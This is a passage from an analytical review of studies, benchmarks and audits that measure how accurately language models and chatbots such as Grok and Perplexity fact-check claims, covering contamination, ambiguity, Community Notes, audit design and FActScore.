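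These results, like those on PolitiFact's six ratings, count against the idea that memorised verdicts explain most of the models' accuracy. Many of the PolitiFact rulings had been on the web for years before the models' cutoffs, yet GPT-4o reproduced only about a quarter of them, so models evidently cannot always recall a published verdict. The scores in that study also changed little with the year of the claim.

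But a rise in accuracy doesn't mean models judge new claims better than old ones. Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained its models further on later material, that a new claim may concern an old event, and that models may judge by tone and plausibility. The mix of claims also changed. Claims up to 2020 came from an existing dataset called X-Fact, and later ones came from a feed of fact-checks that publishers tag for search engines.

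A change in the share of false claims could produce a similar rise. Suppose a model correctly labels 85 per cent of false claims and 45 per cent of true ones. If 60 per cent of the claims are false, its accuracy is 69 per cent. If 90 per cent are false, the same model's accuracy is 81 per cent. Wack and Warren found that professional fact-checkers have rated a shrinking share of claims true. Hoes and colleagues, however, found that ChatGPT was better on true claims than on false ones, in which case a larger share of false claims would lower accuracy. Separate accuracies for true and false claims, before and after the cutoff, would show which effect occurred.

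The models could also raise their accuracy by giving no verdict on difficult claims. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 per cent of all claims. Its accuracy of 73.3 per cent must exclude those claims, since it could not otherwise exceed 57 per cent. If the other models' accuracy also excludes claims without a verdict, each model judged the following share of all claims correctly.

| Model | No verdict (%) | Right when it gave a verdict (%) | Right out of all claims (%) |
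|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 43.0 | 73.3 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 16.6 | 69.4 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 10.4 | 63.8 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.6 | 54.6 | 41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7 | 53.4 | 34 |

By this measure GPT-3.5 did best, although a newsroom that can pass undecided claims to a human may still prefer GPT-4o.

A follow-up on 3,033 claims from August 2024 to February 2025 came closer to testing new knowledge. GPT-4o identified 1,970 of them as referring to events after its training cutoff. When it gave a verdict on these, it was 83.5 per cent accurate, slightly better than its 81.7 per cent on the rest. But it gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970, so it judged about 39 per cent of them correctly. It may have answered mainly where the wording or its background knowledge made the answer fairly obvious.

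Other studies disagree about the effect of the cutoff. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite one study that found a decline on later claims, one that found no abrupt drop, and one that found a decline only for true claims. They argue that comparing claims from before and after the cutoff cannot settle the question, because the subjects and difficulty of claims also change over time.

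### New claims that rest on old facts

He and colleagues therefore looked for contamination claim by claim. They collected 901 claims that professional organisations had checked in the last three months of 2025. They asked each of six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, and had GPT-4o mini list the pieces of evidence in that article and in the professional one. They then used AVeriTeC's matching formula to pair the items in the two lists. They counted a claim as potentially contaminated if the lists matched closely enough on three measures of similarity.

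Between 17 and 29 per cent of the claims met this standard, depending on the model. One was that an English town had cancelled its New Year fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim circulated in December 2025, but the event took place in Scarborough in 2022, when the BBC reported it. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Nobody had made that claim before the models' cutoffs, but there was already reason to doubt it, because senators must be at least 30 and he was born in 2006.

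"Contamination" is used here more broadly than usual, to mean that the model can itself supply much of the fact-checkers' evidence, even if it has never seen the claim or its verdict. A model that applies the age limit for senators is using knowledge, as a human checker would. The overlap between the model's knowledge and the fact-checkers' evidence matters if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a system finds evidence about new events.

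The researchers then let the same models search the web through DEFAME, a system that chooses its own searches, and compared their accuracy on the flagged claims with their accuracy on the rest.

| Model | Training cutoff | Claims flagged (%) | Accuracy on flagged claims (%) | Accuracy on other claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 61.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 60.9 |
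| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.1 | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not known | 20.3 | 57.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not known | 29.3 | 74.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 23.0 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

All six models did better on the flagged claims, although the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Most claims were not flagged, so leaving out the flagged ones would lower the models' overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

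Part of the gap may not be due to memory, because claims about well-documented old events are also easier to check by searching. The researchers found the two groups similar in topic and style, but the amount of available evidence could still differ. The flags are also imprecise. Used alone, the two similarity measures that compare meaning agreed with human judgements on 76 and 82 per cent of a sample. More claims were flagged for GPT-4o mini, whose training data ends two years before the claims, than for GPT-5.2, whose data ends only weeks before, so the measure cannot mainly reflect how recent a model's training data is.

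The researchers removed every claim that any measure had flagged for any model, which left 154. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1 on these, at 0.56, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.52. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest accuracy, at 63.6 per cent. But 68.2 per cent of the claims were labelled "refuted", so all six models were less accurate than a program that always gave that answer, though its macro F1 would be only 0.27.

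### Recognising when there is not enough information

When a rumour first appears, the correct answer is often that nobody can tell yet whether it is true. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models give that answer. The researchers took 737 events from Google's world news in November 2025, had OpenAI's o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, and reviewed every claim. Roughly equal numbers were real, fake and ambiguous. In one of the events, three Chinese astronauts were stranded when debris damaged their return capsule. One ambiguous claim about it was that China had delayed the docking of a rescue craft by 45 minutes to suit state television's evening news.

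The models judged each claim three times, first with only evidence published at least three days before the event made headlines, then with evidence up to that day, and finally with evidence up to three days after it. The evidence consisted of page titles, sources and dates, without the articles. In what the researchers call inference mode, the correct answer is "ambiguous" whenever the evidence so far is insufficient. That was the correct answer for 3,698 of the claims at the first stage and 1,489 at the last.

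| Model | Accuracy, 3 days before (%) | Macro F1, 3 days before (%) | Accuracy, 3 days after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 | 60.9 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 80.7 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 | 54.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7 | 33.5 | 69.4 |

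None of the 18 models was more accurate at the first stage than a program that always answered "ambiguous". Macro F1 is a better measure than accuracy here because it rewards a model for finding the 694 claims that the early evidence did settle. GPT-5.2 had the highest macro F1. Llama 3.3 did very badly, and its accuracy implies that it failed to answer "ambiguous" for at least 72 per cent of the claims that nobody could yet judge.

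The order of the models changed once evidence was available. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy at the last stage, and GPT-5.1 was ahead of the more cautious GPT-5.2. Xu and colleagues rank the models by a single average over all stages, which hides this change. Someone monitoring breaking news might reasonably choose a different model from someone checking last week's stories.

The researchers also scored the early answers against the claims' final labels. A model that judged the 694 settled claims correctly and called everything else ambiguous would get about 49 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 55.8 per cent, so it must have guessed some answers correctly without sufficient evidence. The claims' wording may have helped. One fake claim cites a "leaked internal bulletin", and a model could use such phrases as a shortcut if o4-mini put them mainly in fakes.

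To detect memorisation, *LiveFact* includes a second version of each claim and its evidence with invented names, such as "Wannetta" for "Trump". A model that reasons only from the evidence should give the same answer to both. The researchers multiply the drop in the model's score by the share of answers that change:

SSA factor = (original score − score with invented names) × share of answers changed × 100

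If accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and 20 per cent of the answers changed, the factor would be 1. A high value suggests that the model relies on what it already associates with the names. Some of these associations may be legitimate background knowledge, so a high value does not prove that the model has seen the claims before.

Models also have trouble recognising the rare cases in which evidence is missing. In the experiment with PolitiFact summaries, DeVerna and colleagues told the models to answer "not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant. The matching summary was missing for about 3 per cent of the claims. The models often rated these claims anyway, and often answered "not enough information" when the matching summary was there. Some of the ratings given without the matching summary may not have been mistakes, because another summary might have contained the necessary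 information.

### Claims from Community Notes

*LiveFact* uses claims written by a machine. *COMMUNITYFACT* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) starts from misleading posts on X that users had corrected through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context. A note becomes public only after users with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. GPT-5.5 extracted 15,992 short claims from notes written in 2025, covering politics and finance in five languages. A claim is labelled false if it came from the post and the note refutes it, and true if the note supports it.

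The researchers tested ten models on the 3,578 most recent claims and included each claim's date. Aya-Expanse-32B, an open multilingual model, had the highest macro F1, 69.9 per cent, when answering from memory without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-nano scored 38.1 per cent, about what a model would score by always answering "true".

| Model | From memory (%) | With reasoning (%) | With web search (%) |
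|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 (2026) | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5-nano (2025) | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 65.7 | 61.2 | Not tested |

Reasoning helped two of these models greatly and made the other two slightly worse. Web search helped all three models that had it, including a Gemini model, unlike in the PolitiFact study. All three did better with search than any model did without it.

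As with PolitiFact's articles, part of the verification had been done before the test, because the notes and the sources they cite were already online. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that verification is largely complete once a helpful note exists. Giving the models the URLs of the pages cited in the note made little further difference. It raised Grok-4.3's score by 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.5, and lowered Gemini's by a statistically insignificant 0.7.

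The labels matched the researchers' own fact-checks in 90.3 per cent of an audited sample. If that holds for the whole test, a model that agreed with the researchers on every claim would score only about 90 per cent, so Grok-4.3 was closer to the best possible score than 83.8 suggests. Models may also be able to guess the labels from the wording, because false claims come from misleading posts and many true ones from careful corrections. Training a simple classifier on the benchmark's 12,414 training claims would show how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

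### Articles that mix truth and falsehood

A false claim can also be one detail in a mostly accurate article. For *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), Wang, Koneru and colleagues used language models to write 6,798 fake news articles, based mainly on claims that Snopes had rated. Some are false throughout, such as a report that the Three Stooges performed at the first Super Bowl. Others start from a true claim and either change a small detail or put the claim in a false context. The researchers then had a model polish each article, for instance by adding true facts or invented experts.

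The table shows the percentage of articles that three models identified as fake without searching, using the versions that a model had revised repeatedly.

| How the article was made | GPT-4o, November 2024 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a topic alone | 10.4 | 67.4 | 91.5 |
| Around a false claim | 29.2 | 87.6 | 94.7 |
| True claim with small alterations | 1.6 | 51.7 | 66.0 |
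| True claim with another story's context | 1.8 | 47.3 | 65.8 |
| True claim with invented context | 1.6 | 56.5 | 78.1 |
| Imitation of a real article | 12.4 | 63.7 | 74.9 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both set to medium reasoning, missed far more of the articles built on true claims than of those built on false ones. Benchmarks made up of complete fabrications may therefore overstate how well models detect fake news. Adding true facts or adjusting the style made articles harder to detect than adding invented authorities did, perhaps because an invented expert gives the model another sign that the article is fake.

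The large improvement since GPT-4o is harder to interpret because every article in the collection is fake, so the figures measure recall but not false alarms. A program that called every article fake would score 100 per cent. Newer models may be better at detecting errors, or just more likely to call any article fake. A test would need to include true articles to distinguish between these explanations.

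### Differences between topics

Topic affects accuracy in most of these studies, but not in a consistent direction. Saju and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was wrong on 21.9 per cent of claims about health and pandemics, but 37.1 per cent of those about the economy and environment. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 did much worse on fake articles about COVID-19 and public health than on those about AI and technology. Gemini was also relatively weak on politics, and GPT-5.1 on local news.

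Both results can be right because the tasks differ. Many of the health claims that fact-checkers examined during the pandemic were well-known falsehoods, such as the claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV. A model may have seen such claims and their refutations many times, but it has no such exposure to draw on when it judges a newly written article that changes one detail of a medical study.

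In *COMMUNITYFACT*, scores varied more across combinations of topic and language than across topics alone. Averaged over the five languages, Grok-4.3 with search scored 84 per cent on politics and 83 on finance, and GPT-5-nano scored 77 and 71. But Grok-4.3 scored 92 per cent on finance claims in Japanese and 77 on those in French. Those two groups contain only 127 and 106 claims, so some of the gap is probably due to chance.

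Saju and colleagues also found that all five models judged claims expressed as opinions more accurately than claims stated as facts. GPT-4o was right on 78.8 per cent of the opinions and 64.8 per cent of those stated as facts. The researchers suggest that models judge by tone and plausibility, which help less with specific factual statements. However, GPT-3.5 had sorted the claims into the two groups, and it put the claim about HIV and the coronavirus among the opinions. If it did the same with other familiar conspiracy theories, the "opinions" may have been easier because they were well-known falsehoods. The researchers agreed with its sorting in 48 of the 50 cases they checked, but sorting claims accurately by tone can still group easy ones together.

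## Observations of chatbots that the public uses to check claims

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the claims and already had a verdict for each one. Platforms run their own classifiers on far more posts than any benchmark contains, so their error rates would be valuable evidence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. The requirement covers all automated moderation, including that of spam and nudity, and does not single out misinformation. A platform's overall error rate could be low only because most of what it removes is spam, which is easier to recognise than a false claim.

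The error rate that a platform reports also depends on how it looks for errors. Suppose a platform deletes all 59,000 posts flagged in the earlier million-post example, and counts a deletion as an error only if an appeal succeeds. If appeals succeed for 2 per cent of the 49,500 true posts it deleted, the platform will report an error rate of 1.7 per cent, although 84 per cent of its deletions were wrong. The 500 false posts that the classifier missed would not affect the figure. To estimate both kinds of error, the platform would need people to check a random sample of all posts, including those it left alone.

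Chatbots that answer in public are easier for outsiders to study. On X, a user can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply to a post, and the bot answers in the same thread.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from these two bots between February and September 2025, or 7.6 per cent of all interactions with them. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, put the share at 17.8 per cent of 169,137 exchanges with Grok between March and May 2025. Their sample covered all languages, and they used a language model to classify what each user wanted. Its classifications matched human judgements only moderately well, so the 17.8 per cent figure is approximate.

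The February version of the study by Renault and colleagues compares Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time, which was significantly more often than either bot agreed with them. On posts that both bots had rated, the bots agreed with each other 52.6 per cent of the time, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

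A September version has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to Wack and Warren, it reports that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time on 188 posts, compared with 59.3 per cent among the three fact-checkers. The gap had shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, partly because Grok's agreement rose by 3.4 points but more because agreement among the humans fell by 4.7. With so few posts, changes of this size can easily be due to chance. "Grok-3" could mean the bot on X or the underlying model, so the two versions of the paper may not describe the same system.

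Grok's mistakes could be worse than the fact-checkers' even with similar rates of agreement. For example, a fact-checker who rates a true post "mixed" could have the same rate of agreement as a bot that calls the post false.

### Why the bot and the model behind it can differ

Developers can also send questions directly to a company's model through an API (application programming interface). In the February version, Grok models accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and their agreement was not significantly below the human rate. The study's summary doesn't explain the difference, but several explanations are plausible.

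The bot has different instructions and sources from the model that researchers use through the API. Bobek and colleagues describe it as drawing on live discussion on X and adopting a deliberately humorous persona. If many users are repeating a rumour, the bot may treat their posts as evidence for it. A researcher using the API can leave out both the persona and the discussion thread.

Timing could also matter. Users often ask Grok about a post soon after it appears, and its median response time was 59 seconds in a sample from early 2026. If a researcher tests a model on the same claim months later, the model may have access to findings that reporters and fact-checkers have since published, either through search or through recent training data.

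Part of the difference may also come from interpreting the bot's replies. A researcher can tell a model to choose one label from a list, but the bot writes a short paragraph that a person or another model must turn into a label. For Wack and Warren, two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed or declined, and they agreed on 84 per cent. Each person agreed on only 74 per cent with the language model that sorted the full collection. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply was mixed. Such disagreements alone could make a bot appear to disagree with a fact-checker when both had reached much the same conclusion.

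Researchers could separate these explanations by sending the model the same thread within a minute of the bot's reply, then changing the instructions, sources or required format one at a time. Until they do, a developer's test of the model is weak evidence about the answers users get from the bot.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in comparable studies. Participants' responses depended on their political party when they knew an answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

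### The posts that people doubt

Wack and Warren took a 10 per cent random sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained phrases such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". This gave them 47,899 queries. They excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, which left 29,294 questioned posts. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of these and called 51.4 per cent of them true.

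The human coders in this study checked whether the language model had interpreted Grok's replies correctly, not whether Grok was right. The only check on the verdicts themselves came from another AI system, Perplexity's search model, which judged 600 of the queries, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts. Where it could decide, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones.

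If Perplexity were always right, about 53 per cent of the 19,042 posts would be true instead of 51.4 per cent. Grok would have been wrong about nearly one post in five, but its mistakes in one direction would largely cancel those in the other. The estimate that half of the doubted posts are true is therefore more trustworthy than any single verdict.

The two systems may also make the same mistakes, since both search the web and can find the same misleading pages. In June 2025 a false story spread that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. NewsGuard found that the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X had both confirmed the story, with Perplexity citing "multiple credible reports". A comparison of the two systems would treat their agreement in such a case as evidence that Grok was right.

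The share of false claims differs between a benchmark and the posts that X users doubt because different people select the items. Benchmark builders can decide how many false claims to include, or they can use the mix found by professional fact-checkers, who look for claims that seem wrong. On X, the mix depends on what readers find hard to believe, which may include surprising true stories as well as invented ones. Always answering "refuted" would be right on 61 per cent of AVeriTeC's validation claims, but always answering "false" would match only 48.6 per cent of Grok's clear verdicts on these posts. Developers could therefore raise a chatbot's benchmark score by making it more sceptical, while making it less accurate for users on X.

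The sample may not represent all doubted posts. The search phrases left out "is this real" and "is this fake", which people are likely to use about pictures, and only 5 per cent of the answered queries concerned the authenticity of an image or video. By August 2026, when the researchers collected the text of the questioned posts, 11.5 per cent of those posts had disappeared. If users or the platform removed false posts more often than true ones, the sample contains a smaller share of false posts than the original stream did.

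Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers linked to or named a source that users could check. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent gave no support.

### Answers during breaking news

Speed is Grok's clearest advantage over Community Notes. When Wack and Warren checked the posts that users had asked Grok about, only 3.3 per cent displayed a note, and the median note had appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. But an answer within a minute often comes before there is any reliable evidence. In that situation, many models in the *LiveFact* experiment failed to say that a claim was still ambiguous.

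DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the conflict that June, and reports that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verifications. The story about Chinese cargo planes dates from the same conflict. Even six days after the first such claim appeared, six of the 11 chatbots that NewsGuard asked about it repeated it as fact.

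People use these chatbots more during a crisis. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a new war in the Middle East, mentions of Grok rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. X's owner, Elon Musk, encouraged users to fact-check posts with it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the war Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated images and sometimes answered correctly by citing professional fact-checkers. ASL19 studied Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, its own Persian-language fact-checking service. Replies that cite a fact-checker are more likely than most to be right, so this sample can't be used to estimate Grok's overall error rate.

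Collections of striking mistakes cannot show how often a chatbot is wrong. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists errors about the Bondi Beach attack and American strikes on Iran, and advises against relying on Grok for a single fast-moving story. But Mantzarlis also writes that Grok's assessments may be more often right than wrong at scale and may improve over time. Both statements can be true if the errors are concentrated in the first hours of a story, when many people ask about it.

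### AI-written Community Notes

Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been able to write Community Notes. Volunteers with differing viewpoints rate these notes the same way they rate notes by people. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the American think tank R Street Institute, covers the first seven months, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4 per cent of the total.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
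|---|---|---|
| Displayed, share of all notes (%) | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Displayed, share of notes with a final decision (%) | 88.8 | 68.5 |
| Notes with a final decision, calculated from the rows above (%) | 20 | 13 |
| Median time to a decision (hours) | 6.0 | 6.3 |

Raters seem to like the AI notes, which they praised for being direct, well sourced and neutral. Their most common criticism was that a note was unnecessary. These ratings don't directly measure accuracy, because people with opposing views can agree on a mistaken note or disagree about an accurate one on a partisan dispute. AI accounts and humans also choose which posts to write about, so some of the difference in their ratings may come from AI accounts choosing easier cases.

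X's rules may also explain some of the difference. X never displays notes written to confirm that a post is not misleading, and these make up 19.6 per cent of all notes since 2021. If a fifth of the human notes in the comparison were of this kind and none of the AI notes were, X would have displayed about 11 per cent of the eligible human notes, which is still well below 18 per cent.

AI's share of the Community Notes that readers see rose from an average of 11 per cent in December 2025 to about 18 per cent in early January, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, by Renée DiResta (2026), reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. X cannot see how outside developers built their bots, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Community Notes is unusually open to study because X publishes the notes,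 ratings and scoring code, but these don't reveal which model wrote a note or how it searched for evidence.

Chatbots may also be reducing the supply of human corrections. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou which estimates that requests for Community Notes, new notes and ratings all fell below their expected levels in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Those expected levels were projected from only the previous three months, so the estimate is weak evidence that Grok caused the fall. If it did, chatbots would have fewer notes to cite when they check claims.

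### Three audits of chatbots

Journalists and fact-checking organisations have tested chatbots by asking them prepared questions. Three recent audits are *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact; *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard; and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

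| | Full Fact | NPR with NewsGuard | NewsGuard, quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Simple facts and contested British civic topics | False stories spread by Russia, China and Iran | False claims about topics in the news |
| Number | 22 questions | 30 questions about 15 stories | 10 claims |
| Systems | Several chatbots | Six chatbots and four search engines | 11 chatbots |
| Timing | Every day for ten weeks | Once, in July 2026 | Once a quarter |
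| Who graded | Full Fact's staff | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | NewsGuard |
| What the auditor offers or sells | Training and AI tools; also takes donations | NPR sells no ratings; NewsGuard sells ratings and data | Ratings of news sites and data on false claims |

NewsGuard sells services to technology companies, so a high failure rate in its audit helps promote its products. Full Fact has a less direct interest, because it offers an alternative to relying on a chatbot. These interests are a reason to want the questions, answers and grades made public, although they don't make the results wrong. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, while NewsGuard gives its full report only to people who fill in a form.

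#### Do chatbots give the same answer every day?

Full Fact tested chatbots by repeating its questions. The chatbots answered many of them reliably, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer at all.

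An audit that asks each question once cannot detect this problem. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on four days out of five, a single test has an 80 per cent chance of recording a pass. A user cannot judge from either a pass or a failure how far to trust the next answer. Asking every day for ten weeks gives up to 70 answers to each question, enough to measure how stable they are. But with only 22 questions, it provides little evidence of how the chatbots would do on other subjects.

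In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after it published its own fact-checks. Several models gave false information both times, so publishing a correction does not guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it. However, in the test by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search often found PolitiFact's article.

#### Do chatbots do better than search engines?

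NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of the 15 false stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. The researchers asked the six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six rejected the premise.

An answer counted as a debunking only if it was correct from the start, analysed the premise or the sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that did only some of these things were "muddled", and those that did none were complete failures. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. One chatbot's score on 30 questions would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, and by more if its results on the two questions about a story tended to match. Small differences between chatbots in such a test are therefore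 weak evidence that one is better than another.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above some search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers.

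Both standards in the comparison are generous. A search engine passes if one relevant result does not repeat the story, even if every other result does and the user never clicks on the good one. A chatbot avoids complete failure if some part of its answer is right. Asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their average failure rate on stories that Russia had spread. The result is good evidence that a chatbot can be a reasonable starting point for checking such a story, but weaker evidence that it is better than Google's ordinary results.

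Google objected that many of the failed answers contained useful context and that few people ask such questions. The first objection is partly about what should count as a failure, and NPR's middle category partly addresses it. The second is right about the 25 per cent of answers that did not debunk the story. That figure does not estimate how often chatbots mislead people, because most users ask about other things.

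NPR graded the main point of each answer, not every sentence. Stricter grading gives much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on an audit in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. An answer that correctly rejects a false story but gets a date wrong could pass NPR's audit and fail Forum AI's.

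#### How often do chatbots repeat false claims?

NewsGuard reports that chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026. An earlier edition (NewsGuard, 2025) gave 35 per cent for August 2025 and 18 per cent for a year before. These figures do not form a reliable trend, because the claims come from current news and may be harder in one edition than in another, and because the number of chatbots rose from 10 to 11.

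The grading can also make a cautious chatbot look knowledgeable. In a 2024 NewsGuard audit, described in The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, an answer counted as free of misinformation if the chatbot either debunked the claim or avoided answering. If developers later made a cautious chatbot answer more questions, its failure rate could rise even though it had become no worse at telling true from false.

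That audit used neutral questions, leading questions, and requests from someone who openly wanted to produce disinformation. A chatbot that writes a false article on request may still be able to identify it as false. Including such failures in the total is reasonable in a test of how easily people can misuse a chatbot, but someone who wants to know how well it checks claims needs separate results for the neutral questions.

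### Why tests of false claims miss false alarms

NewsGuard's monitor uses only false claims, and its test with NPR uses only false stories. A chatbot that rejected everything would therefore get a perfect score on both, as it would on the all-fake collection in *Many Ways to Be Fake*.

Suppose one chatbot rejects 95 per cent of false claims but also 30 per cent of true ones. Another rejects 85 per cent of false claims and only 5 per cent of true ones.

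| | Sceptical chatbot | More balanced chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in an audit of false claims (%) | 5 | 15 |
| True claims wrongly rejected (%) | 30 | 5 |
| Error rate if 51.4 per cent of claims are true (%) | 18 | 10 |

The audit would rank the sceptical chatbot first, but that chatbot would make nearly twice as many mistakes on a stream like the one from X. It would also tell many people that accurate reports were false. If companies adjust their chatbots to do well in such audits, they may increase this kind of error without anyone noticing.

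Leading questions have the same weakness, because a chatbot could pass by habitually rejecting the premise of any question that begins with "why did" and mentions a war. To detect this, the auditors would need to ask equally surprising questions about real events, preferably from the same week and with similar coverage. Full Fact's ordinary factual questions help somewhat, since a chatbot cannot answer them correctly by denying everything, but they do not test whether it rejects true stories that sound false.

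Perplexity's review of Grok's answers gives a rough idea of how common false alarms may be. Of the 178 posts that Grok had labeled false and Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity rated about 36 as accurate. Perplexity may be wrong about some of those 36, and a human check of them would show how many.

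## Tests of detectors that judge an AI model's own output

Full Fact and NPR graded chatbots' answers by hand, which is too slow for checking every answer a model gives. Developers automate the work in three main ways: splitting an answer into claims and looking each one up, asking a language model to judge the answer, or training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the numbers inside the model that wrote the answer.

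### FActScore: checking biographies against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. An OpenAI model called InstructGPT split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators removed irrelevant facts and checked the rest against Wikipedia. The score of one biography is

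f = (number of its facts that Wikipedia supports) / (number of its facts),

and a system's FActScore is the average of f over the biographies it agrees to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5 per cent, ChatGPT 58.3 and Perplexity, which can search the web, 71.5. Splitting matters because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. But the score ignores omissions and refusals, so a system can raise it by writing less.

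Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96 per cent of InstructGPT's facts, 90 per cent of ChatGPT's and 88 per cent of Perplexity's, much more often than professional fact-checkers agree about political claims. Biographies consist mostly of specific facts, and the annotators all used the same source. When the researchers reviewed 30 of Perplexity's facts that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found that 3 of the labels were wrong, typically because the information was on a different Wikipedia page.

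Hand labelling cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built programs that retrieve passages from Wikipedia and ask a language model whether each fact is true. They report an error rate below 2 per cent, which is the gap between the estimated and the human score for a whole system, not the share of facts judged wrongly. If 60 of 100 facts are supported, and a program wrongly rejects 20 of those and wrongly approves 20 of the other 40, its estimate of 60 per cent is exactly right even though 40 of its verdicts are wrong.

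| Automated version | Error for InstructGPT (points) | Error for ChatGPT (points) | Error for Perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| ChatGPT without Wikipedia | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Small Llama model with Wikipedia and a second check on wording | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

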